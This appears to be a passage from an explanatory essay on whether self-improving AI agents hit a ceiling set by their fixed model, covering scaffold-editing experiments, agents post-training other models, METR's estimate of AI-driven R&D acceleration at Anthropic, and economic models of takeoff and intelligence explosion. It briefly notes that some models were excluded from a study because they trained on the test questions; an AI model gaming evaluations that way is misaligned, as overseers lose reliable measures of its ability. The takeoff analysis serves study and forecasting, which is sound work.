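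Even the remaining decline in gains could occur without a ceiling. Suppose there are 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and in each round the agent has a 60% chance of fixing each easy bug and a 5% chance of fixing each hard one.

| Round | Unsolved at the start | Solved in this round | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 32.5 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 67.5 | 14.4 | 21.3% |
| 3 | 53.1 | 7.1 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 46.1 | 4.1 | 8.8% |

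The share falls by almost three-quarters, although the agent's chance with any given bug never changes and it would eventually fix all of them.

In the same scaffold, Sonnet passed every test on 71–75% of tasks, compared with 29–38% for Haiku. This large difference between models doesn't show whether Haiku had reached the best it could do in any scaffold. The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect from changing the kind of feedback.

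In every round of the experiment, the agent edited its patch but left its own program, the scaffold, unchanged, which Zhou and colleagues would classify as task solving. The experiment can show how gains shrink when the scaffold is fixed, but not whether rewriting the scaffold would have restored them.

### Programmers slow down too

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at an enterprise software company. A session was a series of commits (saved sets of changes) co-written with AI and less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines changed fell as the session went on. Typically, the late commits changed about half as many lines as the early ones.

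But changes also shrank in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, by about 14% from one commit to the next, compared with 23% in the AI sessions. People usually make large changes first and then polish them, so a fixed model isn't needed to explain the pattern. The number of lines changed is also a poor measure of progress, since a one-line fix can matter more than the thousand-line draft it corrects.

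The researchers checked whether more of what a stronger model writes survives the session, as it should if a stronger model can reach more good changes. The share that survived was no larger in sessions with Opus, Anthropic's stronger model, than in sessions with Sonnet. However, developers chose the models themselves and often used Opus for planning, so the two models may have been doing different work.

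### An experiment to separate the causes

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose testing one model in four scaffolds to find out whether a scaffold can extend what a fixed model can do, but they have not run the experiment.

| Scaffold | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| S0 | It has no tools |
| S1 | It can run tests |
| S2 | It can also search the code |
| S3 | It can also write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds |

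Every agent would work on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after a patch passed. Besides the gain per round, the researchers would measure coverage, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. If S2 solves more tasks than S1 with the same k, the code search has probably made it possible to solve tasks that the agent couldn't solve before.

The prediction is that coverage will level off in each of the first three scaffolds, and at a higher level where new tools extend the agent's reach. Only the fourth, S3, could show a plateau that rises during a run. If coverage were the same in all four, these scaffolds would not have enlarged the reachable set. If gains declined in every scaffold as they do for human programmers, regardless of what each scaffold could reach, ordinary editing habits would explain the data.

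Even a clear success would not show the best the model can do, because a fifth scaffold might do better than S3. The proposed scaffolds also differ only in their tools, so measuring what a fixed model can gain from a new architecture would require further scaffolds in which the agent can rearrange its workflow or add other agents.

### Plateaus that ended without a new model

One experiment comes close to this design. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 reads records of another agent's work and edits that agent's scaffold. Ordinary code rejects an edit if the agent then fails a task it had solved before. On 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research, an agent running on GPT-5.4 never rose above its starting score of 73.8%. After 15 rounds its score had fallen to 49.5%, because small losses that the check had each missed added up.

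GPT-5.4 could do better than this. It reached 87.4% when the team let the system keep several versions of the scaffold and send each question to the version that had done best on similar ones. The score peaked in round 14 and did not fall afterwards. An edit that helped on some questions and hurt on others had been useless with a single scaffold, but the new system could keep it as a separate version.

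The arrangement had been the obstacle, and people had to change it because the system could not have given itself a set of scaffolds. The size of the gain is less certain, because the team used the same questions to edit the scaffolds, route the questions and report the score. Some of the improvement may come from overfitting to those questions.

Progress in the same experiments also stalled because the system kept repeating one kind of edit. On ALFWorld, a test of planning in simulated households, it spent four rounds mostly rewording prompts, and each round added less than one point. In round 3, 80% of the tasks that the system expected an edit to change did change, but by round 7 none did. The system had probably reached the limit of what prompts could do, which is much narrower than the limit of what the model could do.

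*GEAR* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a search for better ways to train a small language model. The baseline made 97% of its total gain in the first 25 of 100 experiments and none in the last 50. Versions that kept several lines of search open improved in every quarter of the run. One of them kept a deeper network that was not the best at first, and that network gave a further gain after a smaller batch size proved helpful in another line of search.

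A model's gains can level off early even when its results are better. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) compares two models on engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found better solutions early and did better overall, while gpt-oss-120b made more of its improvements late. Judging the models by when their gains stopped would have wrongly suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was more limited.

Strong models can also improve when they start with good scaffolds. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), six frontier models each edited their own scaffold, and all gained between 5.6 and 9.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 started at 84.5, so it eliminated at least a third of its failures. The models were evidently below their ceilings at the start, though a single gain gives little indication of how far below.

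### Letting the model design the improvement process

A fixed model may limit an agent in two ways, because the model must both find improvements and use them. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) assigns these jobs to separate models. An optimizer model improves a "skill" (a reusable set of written instructions), and a target model then follows the skill on test questions.

In Xue and Yang's open-ended method, the optimizer decides which evidence to gather, what to rewrite and when to stop. They compare it with SkillOpt, a fixed pipeline that prescribes these steps and accepts only limited edits that improve a validation score. The table shows the results, in percent, on mathematics questions (LiveMath) and search questions (SearchQA). The target model is always Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

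| Optimizer | LiveMath, open-ended | LiveMath, pipeline | SearchQA, open-ended | SearchQA, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting skill) | 30.7 | 30.7 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (weak) | No valid action | 55.7 | No valid action | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (medium) | 49.2 | 58.9 | 68.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (strong) | 65.3 | 61.3 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say this pattern fits their theorem, because freedom to redesign the process helps only as far as the fixed model allows. When the medium model designed its own process, it did worse than the pipeline but still improved on the starting skill, by more than 18 points on LiveMath. The weak model failed because it could not produce a valid command, and the researchers deliberately left its errors uncorrected. An interface that corrected these errors might have let it make some progress.

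In the weak row, Qwen3.5-4B both writes and follows the instructions, like an agent that improves itself, and reaches 55.7% on LiveMath with the pipeline's help. It reaches 65.3% with instructions from GPT-5.5, so it could follow better instructions than it had found. It is unclear whether it could ever have found them itself. This matters because the theorem's ceiling covers only scaffolds that the model itself can construct.

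GPT-5.5 also served as its own target, and its gain depended heavily on the procedure. It started at 38.7% on LiveMath. GEPA, an evolutionary search over instructions, raised the score to 40.3% and used nearly all of its budget for running the target model. The pipeline reached 50.0%, and the open-ended method reached 68.6% with a third of that budget. Anyone who tried only GEPA might have concluded that GPT-5.5 was close to its limit.

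Prior knowledge alone doesn't account for the gain. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the LiveMath skill once without seeing any results, its score fell to 34.7%.

Each score comes from one run, and LiveMath has only 124 test questions, so the medium model's deficit there is 12 questions. Xue and Yang report final scores, which don't show whether gains had levelled off. The optimizer edited only instructions, which Zhou and colleagues treat as an asset in their formula, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of these models would redesign an architecture.

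### When accumulated advice stops helping

Most of these experiments let an agent return to the same tasks many times. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Yusen Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), studies agents that attempt each task only once and have to carry lessons forward. The agents use Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which writes lessons from earlier tasks into a playbook that the model reads.

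Hu first tested whether the part that writes the playbook could itself learn from experience. He gave it a lasting memory in two versions, one of which had first practised by retrying tasks. Neither reliably beat the corresponding ACE baseline on AppWorld, a benchmark of related tasks in everyday apps. With a smaller model, the version with memory wrote a much longer playbook and did worse.

On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied test of tool use, even ordinary ACE brought no consistent gain over agents that learned nothing. To find out why, Hu audited 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had faults in the benchmark itself, and only 35 also had evidence of a fault in the agent. An agent that learns from such failures may therefore be correcting mistakes it did not make. Hu chose tasks with many failures, so these figures don't estimate how common faults are in the whole benchmark.

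The agents in the thesis failed to improve with a fixed model, but the thesis does not show that the model was the limit. Faulty tasks can cap any agent's score, and a lesson from one task may not apply to the next. The agents also did not rewrite their control flow, so the thesis provides evidence about advice in prompts but very little about code.

### Agents that train other models

Coding agents can now post-train a language model, which means training it further after it has learned to predict text. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analyse 1,338 such attempts, each with ten hours on one GPU. The agent's own model stays fixed while it trains another, so this too is work on a product. The records show what an agent does when its progress slows.

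Lim and colleagues separate the training strategy from its execution. The strategy is the choice of training method, data source and sequence of stages. Execution covers the rest, such as fixing bugs and adjusting the learning rate. For an agent that never leaves its first strategy, the distance to the best possible result has two parts:

total gap = (best possible − best with first strategy) + (best with first strategy − score reached)

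If the best possible score is 90, the first strategy can score at most 75, and the agent has reached 70, then executing that strategy better can add only 5 points. The other 15 require a new strategy.

The agents rarely changed strategy, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%). The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by retraining all the weights, while OpenAI's Codex CLI usually began by training only a small number of them.

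In further tests with Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers gave the agent a journal, a library of training advice, and a second agent to evaluate its results. With this help, it closed 75% of the gap between the untrained model and its developer's official version, up from 49% without it. But the agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. More computation also helped little. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer.

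The researchers then restarted one run from its midpoint on each of three benchmarks and told the agent to switch to a particular strategy. All three runs ended with higher scores than the agent had reached on its own, by up to 17.44 points. The agent's scores had therefore leveled off below what the same fixed model could achieve when given a better plan.

When the researchers asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time. They suggest making "continue or switch" an explicit decision after each evaluation, which a self-editing agent could add to its own control flow. This step would probably need more than a general prompt, since the general reminders failed. The researchers also propose training models on pairs of runs in which one switches strategy and the other does not.

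These tests are small, with one restarted run per benchmark and alternatives chosen by people. The researchers also left out several newer models because their results varied widely or they trained on the test questions. Still, the habit of refining a first plan resembles SICA's long series of changes to its editor, and it would hold back architectural change even in an agent capable of making such changes.

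### Training the model and scaffold together

If a fixed model stops an agent from improving, training the model should allow gains to resume. Several systems now train the model as well as improve the scaffold. *Co-Harness* (2026) alternates between the two, keeping one fixed while it changes the other. Changing both at once is impractical because every scaffold test requires complete runs of the agent, and a change to the model alters which scaffold edits make sense.

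The Darwin Agent Team tested this idea with Qwen3.5-9B. With edits to the scaffold alone, the agent peaked at 37.4% on GAIA and 49.0% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Training the model on records from the same process raised the peaks to 41.7% and 54.0%. The team concludes that training broke through a "scaffolding ceiling".

This is the most direct evidence here for a limit set by the model, but a better search might have raised Qwen3.5-9B's plateau without any training. The scaffold-only peaks match the team's main results, which came from developing a single scaffold. With GPT-5.4, that method had stalled until the team allowed several versions, which they did not try with Qwen3.5-9B. The differences also amount to only four or five tasks on each benchmark, and the model was trained on the same tasks used for the final score.

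A new test gives better evidence that training adds ability. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports that a four-billion-parameter model roughly doubled its accuracy on a new exam after training on tasks it had proposed itself, with a code interpreter supplying the answers. This shows that self-directed training can help, but a scaffold might have produced some of the same gain with the original weights.

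Gains may level off because the agent fails to find better scaffolds or because its fixed model can't use them. *Evo²* (2026) could help distinguish these explanations, because it trains the model that proposes scaffold edits and keeps the model that performs the tasks fixed. If scores rise, the fixed model was already able to use better scaffolds, and the proposer had failed to find them before it was trained.

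Comparing models is further complicated because a scaffold and a model can become fitted to each other. In *HarnessForge* (2026), which trains both, the final scaffold averaged 71.9% with earlier versions of the model, and the final model averaged 71.1% with earlier scaffolds. Matched pairs did substantially better. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) also warns that training can disrupt the fit between a model and a scaffold developed for it. A new model can therefore score poorly in an old scaffold even if it could eventually reach a higher score. A fair comparison would require developing a scaffold for each model.

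## What the boundary implies for the speed of AI takeoff

An agent that edits its own code keeps the model it started with, but an AI company replaces its models several times a year. One model's limits therefore matter less for AI research as a whole. That research also needs people, data, experiments and computing hardware, as well as code. If AI came to do most of this research, it might move quickly from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters call that period takeoff and disagree about how fast it would be. The speed depends largely on whether AI accelerates the whole research process or only the coding.

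### Tools that improve tools

In their 2008 exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what sets the pace of improvement. Yudkowsky expected a sharp acceleration once an AI could rewrite the level that evolution and culture had left protected. Hanson called this "meta-level determinism", the idea that the speed of improvement depends largely on the structure of the process that searches for improvements. He preferred to look at how each of the many kinds of tools in an economy helps people improve the others.

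These links can form cycles. For example, better chips make better computers, which engineers use to design better chips. When the cycles are short and the links are strong, a set of tools can improve very fast for a while. Hanson thought such bursts usually end soon, and he counted at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, that would keep such a set of tools to itself and use each improvement to make better tools, until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early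 1970s and broke up. Hanson pointed out that its tools did not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that a few more key ideas would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky put more weight on what he called recursivity, meaning how fast a competitor's output becomes a resource for that competitor or changes its structure. He thought recursivity and advantages that build on earlier ones together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He titled a later post *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*.

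Engelbart's team, much like an agent with a fixed model, could rebuild its tools and rearrange its work, but the brains that designed the next tool stayed the same. An AI company does not have this limit, since its product can do research and each version can replace the last. Hanson's point about small insights may still apply if progress in AI depends on what many people learn separately through trial and error. Engelbart's team is weak evidence either way, because it is a single case and it lost its funding.

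### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose that AI does a share s of the work on a research project k times as fast as people did, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If coding used to take 40 of a project's 100 days and AI does it ten times as fast, the coding takes 4 days and the project takes 64, so the speed-up is 1.56. Even instant coding would leave the other 60 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 1.67.

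| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 20 |

Widening the range of work that AI can do therefore helps much more than making it faster at work it already does. An estimate based on the share of work AI does today will be far too low if AI later chooses the experiments and interprets the results too. It can also be too high, because someone has to review what the AI produces, which adds to the work that remains.

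The formula also assumes that each project needs the same mix of work as before. When code takes less effort to write, researchers may write much more of it, for instance to run analyses they once skipped. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. According to the discussion of Kwa's note, if coding had taken half of the researchers' time and projects still needed the same mix of work, code output could at most have doubled. So either researchers now use more code per project, or much of the new code is longer or less useful than before.

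Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as it used to be, and concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. For example, suppose research output is proportional to the square root of the code times the square root of all other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

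### What the measurements at Anthropic cover

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In a system card (the document that accompanies a new model) from the same month, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the speed-up was given as 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5.

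METR then made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this very uncertain and thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

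The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not capture all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

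METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI, though it attributes part of the initial rise in late 2025 to other causes. If the pace has doubled, and if the 80% is read simply as a share of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but defended them in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and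 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. In METR's own survey from May, the median reported increase in speed was three times, but the reported increase in the value of work was only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risks from automated research.

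These figures measure quite different things:

| Figure | Who produced it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of merged code written by Claude | Anthropic | Code |
| Eight times as much merged code per day | Anthropic | Code |
| Claude "leads" 26% of research and development | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | Who is responsible for the work |
| About 12 times as productive | Anthropic's employees | Each person's own work |
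| Benchmark scores grow 1.9 times as fast | METR, using Anthropic's index | The results of the whole process |

Only the 26% concerns the organisation of research. It suggests that Anthropic has handed responsibility for some projects to Claude, but not that Claude found a better way to organise the research. The 1.9 includes the effects of any such change, but does not separate them from the effects of faster coding.

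The factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

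The evidence doesn't settle which side of the line Anthropic is on. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a faster baseline would make the present speed-up smaller. The index may also overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani contrast these with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and may not show the same acceleration.

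### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If progress doubles in speed for a year, that year alone can't show whether the pace has doubled once or will keep doubling every year. Over three years, counting the first, a one-time doubling would bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace, while yearly doubling would bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what the second future requires. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress while outside inputs, such as researchers and training compute, stay constant. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to train an AI model of a given ability. Between 2019 and 2026, the compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 on its original training measure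 fell by a factor of 700.

Higher efficiency affects later progress in two ways. It makes further improvements easier or harder to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps to find them. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the flow of new improvements when efficiency rises by 1% and AI capabilities stay the same. The flow rises by b percent for each 1% rise in capabilities, and capabilities rise by c percent for each 1% rise in efficiency.

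For example, suppose a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, which are invented values. The sum a + bc is then 0.7, so a 1% increase in efficiency makes improvements arrive only 0.7% faster. The percentage growth rate therefore falls as efficiency rises, unless people add researchers or compute. If AI became twice as useful for research, b would rise to 1.0 and the sum to 1.1, and growth would speed up. Even a fully automated laboratory could slow down, because the sum can stay below 1 if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

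*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar boundary, which an AI crosses when an improvement adds enough research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. This boundary is not a particular level of intelligence. The paper also notes that current evaluations measure parts of the self-improvement loop but not how much a better AI researcher speeds up later AI development.

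Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless make a rough calculation. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, they find, each additional point on the Epoch index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4.0. They conclude that AI progress has not yet reached the threshold, but that the gain per point has been increasing and could pass 15% in the near future.

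The 9% is a rough estimate, and engineering productivity may not be a good guide to research productivity. METR's later finding does not contradict the estimate, because progress can double for a time even if the loop is too weak to keep it accelerating, particularly while companies are still adding staff and chips.

The acceleration could also be real but temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model requires two processes whose compute costs add up, and that AI helps to improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency A follows from

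1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both start at 2, then A is 1. A tenfold improvement in the second process raises A to 1.82, and no further improvement to it can raise A above 2. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to algorithms. Other algorithms have natural limits. For instance, if the programs that run on a chip already use it at 50% efficiency, better programs can run at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with designing network architectures. The self-editing agents showed a similar tendency when they kept improving their editing tools. If the same holds for AI research as a whole, optimisation could speed up sharply, but further progress could then be held up by harder design questions.

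A spurt might also leave most of the economy unaffected. The self-improvement loop requires only the narrow skills that improve algorithms, so AI could become much better at those without improving as fast at other valuable work.

### Compute, experiments and coordination

People who expect a fast, software-driven takeoff point out that automated AI researchers are themselves software, so their workforce can grow without waiting for new chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in this growth. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they amount to a larger workforce, which produces still better and more efficient systems and so grows again. According to the paper, once AI can do all of the research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand the workforce a hundredfold.

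The main objection is that researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a hundred times as many AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute. Attempts to measure how far additional labour can make up for scarce experimental compute have been inconclusive. Algorithmic progress has also always coincided with rapid growth in compute, so there is little historical evidence of what happens without that growth.

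Cotra expects limited compute to slow progress but not block it. Capabilities grow through both training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast for total growth to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She then assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding new algorithms, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speedup therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Because the easiest ideas are found first, she estimates that it would now take about ten times the labour.

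This matches what Anthropic's employees say about their own productivity, but their answers are too unreliable to add much support. The calculation is more useful for showing how much the drag would slow progress. Even a tenfold increase in labour would only double the pace, and the increase would have to keep growing to maintain that pace.

METR's result, if correct, counts against the strictest version of the compute objection. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which could not happen if training compute alone determined the pace. Experimental compute could still limit progress, however, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says it saw no significant obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress in the next 12 months, but adds that it is not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of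 the obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

Cotra goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds implies superintelligence within a year. That follows only if improvements in AI keep raising research productivity fast enough to overcome both limited compute and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues' figures indicate that they did not in September, but METR's later estimate makes a stronger feedback loop more plausible.

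Coordination is a separate obstacle, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person. Cotra argues that AI avoids part of this problem. She pictures one researcher doing everything ten times as fast, rather than gaining nine colleagues. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people. A faster researcher needs no more handoffs than a slow one, but still has to wait for slower colleagues to make decisions and for experiments to finish.

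So far people make most of those decisions. Anthropic's researchers told METR that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In experiments by Lim and colleagues, agents improved how they carried out a training strategy but hardly ever changed the strategy, which may be one reason. If people have to keep choosing the research directions, the time this takes will limit how much even very fast coding can speed up research, as Amdahl's law describes. Handing those choices to AI would raise that limit, but it would change how research is organised, and the figures on merged code don't measure how well AI would make those choices.

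The wider economy can speed up takeoff or slow it down. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, so a loop too weak to sustain itself through software alone might sustain itself with the extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect this route to be slower, and they warn that power, capital or regulation could hold it back.

Discoveries can also spread between companies. In 2008 Hanson listed information leaks among the factors that keep one competitor from pulling far ahead, and thought they had helped spread the gains from farming and industry. Anthropic's redactions are meant to prevent such leaks. If the redactions work, other companies will advance more slowly than they otherwise would, but Anthropic's lead may grow.
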